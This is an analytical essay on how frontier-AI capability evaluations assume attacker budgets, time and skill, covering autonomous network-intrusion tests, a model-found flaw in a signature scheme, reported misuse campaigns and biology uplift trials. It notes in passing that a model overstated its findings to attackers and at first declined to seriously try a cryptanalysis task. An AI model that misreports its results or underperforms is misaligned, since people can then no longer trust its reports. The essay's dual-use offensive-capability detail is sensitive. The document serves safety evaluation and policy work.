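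Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, which limits its cost. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the approximate price of a full run in July 2026. The last column below shows how many runs RAND's amateur could buy with their $1,000 budget.

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Full runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | 11 |
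| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | $46 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open weights) | $1.19 | 840 |

The cheapest model isn't necessarily the best value. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier. If a model keeps stalling at the same step, 840 runs may achieve little more than one. But GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 for about half the price. AISI judged that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

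### What a larger budget buys

Until late 2025, testers had some reason to set low token limits, since models tended to lose track of long tasks and extra tokens rarely helped. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released in November 2025. Working with Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the larger limit were still affordable, costing about $10 on average and never more than $60.

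Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. The table extends this example to larger budgets and prices it at the Opus rate of $85 per 100 million tokens.

| Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Chance of success |
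|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $1.70 | 5% |
| 50 million | $43 | 30% |
| 100 million | $85 | 35% |
| 650 million | $550 | 50% |

The last two rows assume that the trend continues, which it can't do forever, but they show why a tester and an attacker may reasonably stop at different budgets. At $550 an attempt, a laboratory that has to repeat 70 tasks five times each would spend almost $200,000, while a criminal who cares about one target would find the same price per attempt cheap.

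The smooth curve probably combines many separate jumps. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task with the time the task takes a person, and found that tasks that take people longer generally need more tokens. Each increase in the token limit therefore lets agents solve another group of tasks. The relationship is loose, and AISI has tested it only on cyber and software tasks.

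*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) examined how often a test's token limit was too low to show what a model could do. It counted a model as having levelled off if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point to its score. On 71 narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The weakest of the five had stalled early, and the strongest, a later version of Mythos Preview, had levelled off near the maximum score.

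Raising the budget has different effects in other fields. On one software engineering benchmark, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points, whereas a tenfold increase added almost 12 on a set of hard mathematics problems. A developer therefore can't use one "generous" budget to test for every danger. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across the full range of budgets, to indicate what both well-resourced and poorer actors could achieve.

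Results also depend on how an attacker divides the budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among several short attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, as it does when it attacks a network. The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each has the same chance of success, but an attempt that runs out of tokens halfway through a long attack may have no chance.

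A low budget can also make progress look slower. AISI estimates the length of task that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task would take an expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI limits these tests to 2.5 million tokens because, without a limit, the best models succeed too often to calculate a figure. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on a later analysis in which the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, with the length doubling every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91. A developer that tests with the smaller budget could therefore underestimate what its current model can do and expect the next one to cross a threshold later than it will.

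### From three successes in ten to twelve in twelve

The results on AISI's ranges improved in several steps during 2026.

| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
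| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its average was still rising at 100 million tokens, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance, but the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

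AISI planted weaknesses in both of those ranges for the model to find. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI built a third range, Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. It simulates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

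GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed $429 and 42.6 hours. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that the models found unintended routes without human help. AISI said the result supports OpenAI's decision to place both models at its Critical threshold.

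Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started like an intruder who already had a foothold.
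- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems. This gave the models less to search, though also fewer ways in.

The models also had no internet access, which an ordinary attacker would have. AISI describes the results as a lower bound and says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

For a resource assumption, the spread of costs matters more than the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If this was also the cheapest run, a tester who stopped every attempt at $50 would have recorded about one success in twelve attempts. Stopping at $168 would have given about six successes, and setting no limit would have given twelve. A developer with a small testing budget could therefore have rated this model as unreliable.

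An attacker who can pay for complete runs gains little from extra attempts. Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, that the model would succeed at least 78% of the time under these conditions. If a model succeeded only 2% of the time, the outcome would depend almost entirely on how many attempts the attacker could afford.

### The attacker behind the $168 figure

RAND's weakest attacker, an amateur with $1,000 and several days, has enough money and time for Zero Energy and could pay for five attempts at the median price. But RAND's amateur starts outside the target, while AISI's models started with extra access inside it. The models also worked without refusals, which an amateur can't get just by paying to use them.

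With safeguards on, refusals are a larger obstacle than they were a few months earlier. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a jailbreak test where GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. It offers the more permissive version of Astra only through its programme for vetted defenders. The person in AISI's test therefore resembles a dishonest security professional with approved access, or someone who has stolen such an account or the weights, more than an amateur with an ordinary paid account.

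That distinction may be temporary. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, a comparable one would arrive between January and April 2027, and anyone with enough hardware could then run it without the developer's safeguards. AISI warns that the past gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps, so these dates are only a guide to when the assumption about access might fail.

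### The attacker behind the $100,000 figure

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, with a much larger budget, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Finding it took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in usage charges. Digital signatures let computers check who sent a message, and HAWK's designers intended it to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition.

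For HAWK's smallest keys, the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, and nobody had deployed the scheme, so it didn't endanger any live system. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from the competition a day after Anthropic published it.

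One researcher supervised the work. They had a background in theoretical computer science but were not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, and mostly advised on managing the project.

| | Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra | HAWK with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | $168 (median) | About $100,000 |
| Time | 15.4 hours (median) | About 60 hours |
| Spending per hour | $11 | $1,667 |
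| People | None during the attack | One researcher, giving occasional direction |
| RAND grade with a large enough budget | OC1, amateur | OC3, criminal syndicate |
| Result of success | Control of one network | A weakness in every copy of the scheme |

The HAWK project doesn't fit any single grade on RAND's scale. It had one supervisor and lasted days, like an amateur's operation, but it cost ten times what a lone professional can spend. The project used money in place of time and staff by buying many hours of AI work at once. The attack would therefore fall within a limit of "one person for one week" but exceed a limit of "$10,000".

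Attackers would probably also have different motives for spending the two amounts. For $100,000, a criminal could pay for almost 600 median runs of the Zero Energy kind, and each success might yield something to sell. Breaking a signature scheme that nobody has deployed gives an attacker nothing to steal. A secret weakness in a widely used scheme would mainly suit an intelligence service, which could exploit it for years against many targets. If the service published the method, others could repeat the attack without paying for the research.

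A model can also work on a published cryptographic scheme in private, whereas in a network attack a defender may notice a failed attempt and shut the model out. An attacker working on cryptography can therefore keep trying for as long as the money lasts.

Checking a result sometimes takes longer than finding it. Mythos Preview produced a second result, an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, also for about $100,000. It found the improvement in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because a computer could run all of it. A budget for AI research that covers only tokens may therefore leave out the cost of researchers to check the results.

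The researcher supervising the AES work also had to persist. At first the model responded that improvement was impossible and did not seriously try. A short message from the researcher changed its approach, and later messages kept it from switching to an easier target. Writing these messages required little knowledge of cryptography, but an attacker who accepted the first answer would have found nothing.

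Anthropic's figures are for two projects that succeeded. Anthropic has since found smaller improvements against several other schemes but has not given their costs. An attacker who chose targets in advance would also have to pay for attempts in which the model found nothing useful, so the expected cost of a comparable discovery could be well above $100,000.

### From a test bill to an attacker's bill

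Irregular's measure of cost per success includes one missing expense, the cost of failed attempts. Testers add up the cost of every attempt and divide by the number of successes. If a model costs $85 a run and succeeds in three runs out of ten, each success costs about $283. AISI found that this figure is high when the token limit is too low for most attempts to finish, falls as the limit rises, and increases again once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest figure is a reasonable estimate of what an efficient attacker would pay for the model.

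This still leaves out part of the cost. Suppose an attacker uses a model as cheap as GPT-6.2 Astra and targets a new network with each attempt, but the targets' security teams stop nine attempts in ten.

| Expense | Per attempt | Per success |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | $168 | $1,680 |
| Initial access and infrastructure | $500 | $5,000 |
| Two hours of skilled supervision | $200 | $2,000 |
| Total | $868 | $8,680 |

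Only the $168 comes from a test, and the other figures are assumptions. Under these assumptions, a success costs almost nine times the amateur's limit but is just within a lone professional's $10,000. Model usage is less than a fifth of the total, so halving the price of tokens would save only about 10%. Doubling the success rate to one in five would halve the total to $4,340. A better model or better scaffolding can therefore help an attacker more than a cheaper model, even if each attempt uses just as many tokens.

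The hypothetical leaves out the consequences of getting caught, which could deter some attackers. It also treats supervision as a small task. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* notes that a complete operation can take an expert weeks or months of guided effort. If an AI agent needs close guidance throughout, the supervisor's wages could quickly exceed the cost of the model.

There is still little evidence about how defenders affect the results. AISI has let several frontier models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own computing platform that had the same detection systems as the live version. It reports that every model found something worth fixing. This shows that models can find flaws in a real system, but finding a flaw for the system's owner is easier than staying hidden from a team trying to stop the attack.

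Better tools can reduce costs much faster than a fixed test suggests. RAND researchers gave people chatbots based on the best models of August 2025 and up to eight hours to attempt a set of hacking challenges. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code, software that lets a model run commands and work through many steps, on the same challenges. With models available in April 2026, Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

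The researchers used simple instructions that required no meaningful knowledge of security, and stepped in mainly when a process got stuck. The comparison shows that results from novice trials can go out of date within a year, even if the novices and their budgets stay the same. The models and the software around them improved at the same time, so it isn't clear from the comparison which change mattered more.

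Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another had left on the target, which saved time and money. An attacker may similarly benefit from a break-in someone else has already paid for. Tests that reset the network before every attempt exclude this saving.

### Attackers that developers have caught

Developers' reports of real campaigns describe attackers with very different levels of skill. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, with ransom demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000. It also describes a much less skilled criminal who sold AI-written ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and appeared unable to build it alone. The second criminal closely matches the novice whom most developers worry about in their frameworks, but also supplied other criminals.

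In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a small number. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation. The model sometimes overstated what it had found, so the operators had to check its claims.

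A state group with its own experts thus chose a commercial coding tool. Such a group already has the skills, and the main benefit of AI is that it can work on more targets at once. Frameworks that concentrate on novices would miss this benefit. OpenAI's October 2025 report on malicious use likewise found that attackers mostly used models to speed up familiar methods rather than to gain new offensive abilities. These reports predate the models that completed AISI's ranges, so they provide little evidence of what the same groups could do a year later.

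Irregular mentions a more recent intrusion in which a swarm of autonomous agents worked for several days and crossed several security boundaries. The Hugging Face break-in showed that such an attack can happen without a malicious customer behind it.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 cyber report advises companies to name the attacker and the resources an attack requires. To turn these scenarios into assumptions, it recommends describing the weaknesses, methods, stages and likely impact of each attack. It also recommends that developers state which attacker intentions they are considering and revise their assumptions as incident reports and other intelligence come in.

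The Forum found that its members' thresholds mostly concern either a novice who gets significant help or a model that attacks without human intervention. Microsoft's highest threshold is a partial exception because, besides help for a low-skilled attacker, it covers a model that enables a "well-resourced and expert actor" to use new methods against hardened targets. That would include a state group, although Microsoft doesn't attach a budget to "well-resourced".

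The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether developers should judge the help one attacker receives or the combined effect on many. The choice matters when attacks are cheap. A model that lets one more amateur break into one small company may do limited harm, but the harm could be severe if 10,000 amateurs can do the same in a week. A threshold based on a single attacker's resources would not distinguish between these cases.

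The Forum advises that threat scenarios specify resources but doesn't suggest any amounts. The campaign reports offer little help in choosing them, because they give ransom demands and ransomware prices, which show what attackers hoped to earn, but not what they spent on AI. Developers can't see what an attacker paid for servers or stolen logins, but they know how many tokens each banned account used. Publishing that figure, even as a range, would let outsiders compare real attackers' token use with the budgets in tests.

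## Biology trials: how time, skill and laboratory access are fixed

A computer can check whether a simulated break-in worked, but testing whether a model helps a beginner in a laboratory takes people, equipment and weeks of work. Written tests are quicker, and models have done well on them since early 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research group, expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on one common test, even on questions in their own specialities. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions of this kind. To learn what such scores mean in practice, researchers run controlled trials of uplift. The kind of attacker a trial represents depends on how long the researchers give participants, what participants may already know and what equipment they can use.

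### The threshold for non-experts

Most developers' biological thresholds are variations on the question of whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Frontier Model Forum set out this question in May 2025. A model could help by reducing the expertise, resources or time these people would normally need. The threshold doesn't specify how many months they have or whether they have a laboratory, so anyone who tests a model against it has to decide both.

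The Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of test to cover separate obstacles, such as acquiring materials, fixing failed experiments and releasing the agent. Each trial covers only some of these obstacles.

The Forum found full agreement only that it is important to measure help for low-skilled attackers. Some members also grade help for experts, and Microsoft's 2025 thresholds did so in the most detail. A model reached Medium if it gave an existing expert some help with a known threat. OpenAI's two thresholds don't cover that case.

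### Three trials of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran it in the summer of 2025, using tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial done entirely on computers.

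Anthropic ran the third trial, in which participants planned how to acquire a bioweapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the trial's design. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that, after this trial and other tests, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help to require ASL-3 safeguards.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer trial | Anthropic's planning trial |
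|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | 57 biology novices, 47 of them with a background in science or technology | Contractors, in groups of 8–10 |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for a task | Up to two days |
| Model access | Any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without safety classifiers | Several language models | Claude without safeguards |
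| Comparison group | Internet, with AI tools blocked | Internet | Basic internet resources |
| Outcome | Completing three core laboratory tasks | Accuracy on eight sets of biology problems | Quality of a written plan, marked by Deloitte |
| Result | 5.2% succeeded with models and 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 times as accurate with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | Anthropic couldn't rule out ASL-3 |

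Only nine people completed the core laboratory tasks, four with models and five without, which is too few to establish that models made no difference. The upper end of the interval corresponds to a success rate of about 17% with models, against 6.6% without. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 40% and 19%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

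Outside forecasters had also expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their overall forecast was 27% with models and 12% without.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial, including the easier ones, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. A fourfold gain like the one in the computer trial therefore looks unlikely for these participants and models, but a doubling remains possible.

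Participants in the computer trial succeeded if they got a correct answer from a model. In the laboratory, they would also have had to recognise the answer as correct and carry it out by hand. Model users in the computer trial beat the experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert baseline, so a developer that relied on that trial could conclude that models turn novices into experts, while one that relied on the laboratory trial could conclude that models barely help.

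### Time and persistence

The laboratory sessions add up to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, while Anthropic's 2025 policy assumed that a novice had up to a year. Participants also had to stop studying when each session ended, whereas an attacker could continue in the evening.

It is unclear which group would have gained more from extra time. Model users succeeded at cell culture, one of the core tasks, about six days sooner than the other group. That advantage matters to an attacker with a deadline, but the other group might have caught up in a longer trial. On the harder tasks, extra weeks might have favoured the model users. A larger share of them had reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and some might have gone on to finish a task.

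A two-day planning exercise can test whether participants can work out how to get hold of materials, which the laboratory trial left out. But a plan can score well by being convincing on paper, and the person who wrote it may be unable to carry it out, even given two years.

The cell culture result became statistically significant when the analysis included only people who attended at least 35 sessions. Among everyone who started, 69% of model users and 55% of the others succeeded (P = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63% (P = 0.025). A determined attacker probably resembles this second group. But the comparison within it is less reliable, because the model users who stayed may differ from the others who stayed, and because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks, which makes a chance finding more likely.

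### A free laboratory and nobody to ask

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of supplies. They had to work out which supplies they needed, but did not have to buy them or set up the laboratory. In this respect, participants resembled an attacker with far more resources than the word "novice" suggests.

In other respects, the trial assumes a threat actor with few resources. Participants worked alone and could not use email or messaging, or post questions on forums. A real novice might have a friend with a biology degree, or belong to a group.

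The trial's success rates allow a rough estimate of how the outcome would change if several novices attempted the same task separately and only one had to succeed.

| Group and task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| One person, cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Three people, cell culture | 97% | 91% |
| One person, all core tasks | 5% | 7% |
| Ten people, all core tasks | 41% | 49% |

For cell culture, going from one person to three cuts the advantage from using a model from about 14 percentage points to six, because a group of three would usually succeed without one. For the core tasks, the number of people matters far more than the model. These figures assume that attempts are independent, and the last two rows are based on just nine successes. They aren't estimates of anyone's chance of making a weapon, since Hong and colleagues simplified some tasks and didn't ask participants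 to combine them into one project. But they show that a finding of "no uplift" for individuals is compatible with a worrying success rate for groups, with or without AI.

### Untrained users

Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using language models, but some then made little use of them. The most tokens anyone used in eight weeks was 1.4 million, whereas AISI allows 100 million for a single attempt at a simulated network. Two-fifths of the model users never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

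In the computer trial, models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Cyber testers try to find the most a model can do, but a trial with untrained users measures only what those users can get from it. That is the right measure for an amateur who has just opened an account, but it underestimates what someone could do after six months of practice, or by downloading software that another person has built around the model, a possibility that METR raises.

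Participants who used models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that using models effectively may take more prompting skill than participants had.

### The comparison group

The laboratory trial compared access to AI models with access to an internet from which the organisers had removed every AI tool they knew of. Few attackers now have to work without AI. The comparison is still useful for measuring how much AI has added in total, and it is close to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's policy and the 2023 baseline in Anthropic's.

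A trial can also compare a new model with older ones. In April 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview helped experts write a complete protocol for a difficult virus that was already in the published literature. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the results, reports that participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, and that nobody produced a complete protocol. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since participants made fewer errors with Opus 4.5 than with the newer Opus 4.6.

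The comparison group's skill also limits how much uplift a trial can find. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory study in which the company saw no evidence of uplift, but even the internet-only participants did surprisingly well. If nearly everyone succeeds without a model, a model has little room to help, so a finding of no uplift is less reassuring.

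### Is practical skill still the limit?

Some researchers think no amount of written advice will get novices very far. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, for example, argues that people learn laboratory skills from mentors at the bench, not from reading.

The fullest version of this case comes from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She studies biodefence at George Mason University. Her main example is a Soviet weapons plant in Kazakhstan that received detailed protocols and samples from the institute that had designed an anthrax weapon. The plant still took five years to produce it, and needed the original scientists to come and work alongside its staff. She draws several conclusions:

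- Part of the necessary knowledge belongs to a team, so no single member can write it down or take it elsewhere.
- Instructions need adapting to local equipment and conditions, which takes experience.
- Making an agent is only one stage, and a project can fail at any of the later ones.
- A novice can't tell when a model's advice is wrong.
- Secrecy makes all of this harder, because a group that is hiding can't organise itself in the ways that help people learn.

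Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that critics treat very different skills as a single barrier. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole procedure in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard. They note that about 7,500 students, some still at high school, enter one genetic engineering competition each year.

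The laboratory trial supports parts of both arguments. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But very few participants completed all the core tasks, even though they had a free laboratory and did not have to hide their work.

A later analysis changes the explanation for some of those failures. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with RAND to study participants' notebooks and conversations with models. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer, before starting the work by hand. The original analysis credited 56 model users with the right choice. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made the handwork look like the main obstacle. But many had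 also requested wrong materials, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate for the handwork was 41%.

The true rate for novices in general may be lower, because people who chose well may also be better with their hands, but the models' bad advice clearly caused some of the failures. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices can't spot errors. It also makes the barrier less permanent, because a more accurate model makes fewer errors. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect that new trials could find more uplift.

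There is much less evidence about materials and secrecy. Experts who tested a newer model for Anthropic's *System Card* on Claude Mythos 5.1 found it very strong at logistics and at avoiding detection, but they were judging only written plans. Anthropic plans to drop its test of whether models can help customers get past DNA suppliers' checks, because it increasingly doubts that the scores reflect real-world success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that the threat of an inspection or police activity has led past weapons programmes to stop work, move equipment or destroy part of their stock. None of the three novice trials imposed disruptions like these, so their success rates are probably higher than someone working in secret would achieve.

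### Why expert teams are harder to test

Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns a well-resourced team of trained biologists who lack only a world-leading specialist. A trial of such teams would be much harder to run than one with novices. Active Site's trial with novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and it still had too few successes to answer its main question. It had 153 participants, and replacing each with a team of five would require 765 scientists. Developers released four new frontier models while the novices were working, so the results of a team trial would also be out of date by the time they arrived.

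Success is also harder to define. The organisers of a novice trial can check a result against an established protocol, but nobody has a protocol for a new weapon, and letting a team build one to test it would be unacceptable. Anthropic uses several substitutes for these checks.

In one type of evaluation, a panel of experts works with the model and rates its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. In April 2026 Anthropic's sign that a model might have crossed the higher threshold was a 4 from at least a third of the panel and at least three people. The median rating for Mythos Preview was 2, and nobody gave it a 4. In September the biologists' median for Mythos 5.1 was also 2. These ratings depend on who is on the panel, since an insight that seems rare to a recent graduate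 may be familiar to a leading specialist. One of the three chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 0, while the other two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

Another substitute is a planning trial involving people with PhDs in biology. No participant who used Mythos Preview produced a catastrophic scenario without critical shortcomings, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. This is fairly direct evidence that the model didn't replace an expert, though only for planning.

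For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease, a harmless task that calls for similar expertise. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them from the generalist teams, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

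The exercise had only five teams and no group working without the model, so it can't establish how much the model contributed. But it comes closer than the other tests to measuring what the threshold describes, and its result is the least reassuring. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. It still placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch.

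Anthropic also compares models with people on narrow technical tasks. One task, designing genetic sequences, has a comparison group of 57 people from the top of the US job market for work that combines biology and machine learning. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to nearly match the leading experts. A computer can score this test precisely, but sequence design is only one of many jobs a weapons team would have to do.

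The verdict also depends on what counts as help. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that on a literal reading of its threshold, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave expert teams "significant help" by making them more productive. In May it adopted wording that rules out this reading by requiring a model to replace the missing specialist. In June it judged Mythos 5 below the new threshold, though much less clearly than earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The expert ratings suggest that much of this help is saved time, but none of these exercises measures how much sooner a well-funded team would finish.

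## What follows from assuming a poorer or a richer attacker

A model may only save time for a well-funded team, while a poor attacker may be unable to pay for enough attempts to benefit at all. A hypothetical case shows how much the verdict on a model can depend on which attacker is assumed.

Suppose a model can find a flaw that lets an attacker take over a type of controller used in water treatment plants. Each attempt costs $1,000 in computing and has a one in 1,000 chance of success. The attacker tests the results on a controller at home, so failures alert nobody. The developer's threshold is an uplift of ten percentage points in the attacker's chance of success within a year, compared with spending the same money on human researchers.

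### One capability, four budgets

| Budget | Attempts | Chance with the model | Chance without it | Uplift (points) | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1 | No |
| $100,000 | 100 | 9.5% | 1% | 8.5 | No, narrowly |
| $10 million | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 40% | 60 | Yes |
| $1 billion | 1 million | Over 99.9% | 99% | 1 | No |

Assuming a richer attacker doesn't always make the test stricter. An attacker with $1 billion can hire so many experts that the model adds almost nothing. A developer that considered only this attacker would therefore reach the same verdict as one that considered only the amateur. A threshold that covers every attacker up to a stated budget avoids this problem.

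The next table shows what might follow from each assumption. The security levels are RAND's and assume a thief with the same budget as the user. The table's figures for how many attackers would try are invented, because nobody has a reliable count. It is safe to assume only that the number falls as the budget rises, since fewer groups have more money.

| Budget | Safeguards on use | Protection of the weights | Attackers who would try | Extra successes because of the model |
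|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Ordinary refusals and account bans | SL1 | 10,000 | 10 |
| $100,000 | The same, plus closer monitoring of heavy users because of the near miss | SL3 | 500 | 43 |
| $10 million | Only vetted users can look for such flaws | SL4, and no open release | 20 | 12 |
| $1 billion | Nothing beyond the ordinary | SL5, if the thief might pass the weights on | 3 | Fewer than 0.1 |

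The last column multiplies the number of attackers by the uplift. The model does the most damage through the $100,000 groups, which the threshold narrowly excludes. The amateurs are almost harmless individually, but together they add nearly as many successes as the $10 million groups.

If the developer assumes an amateur attacker but a richer group is interested, it will have released the model with only ordinary safeguards. It can tighten them later on a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights it has published. If it assumes a $10 million group and no such group is interested, the stricter safeguards hurt legitimate users. Security staff at water companies lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, small firms may struggle to get vetted, and everyone waits longer for the model. The gap between Astra's results with and without vetted access showed that the loss can be large.

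Developers can weigh the two errors by comparing the cost of restrictions with the harm they would prevent. Suppose the restrictions cost $100 million a year and would prevent a $2 billion disaster. They are worth imposing if the yearly chance of that disaster without them is above 5%. For a $200 billion disaster, the threshold is 0.05%. Developers therefore have reason to plan for less likely attackers when the possible harm is greater, although they can rarely estimate such small probabilities well.

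### How fast the price falls

These verdicts change over time even if attackers' budgets stay the same. If the cost of a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, an attack that costs $1 million today will cost $100,000 in one year and $10,000 in two. A lone professional could then afford an attack that today requires the budget of a criminal syndicate.

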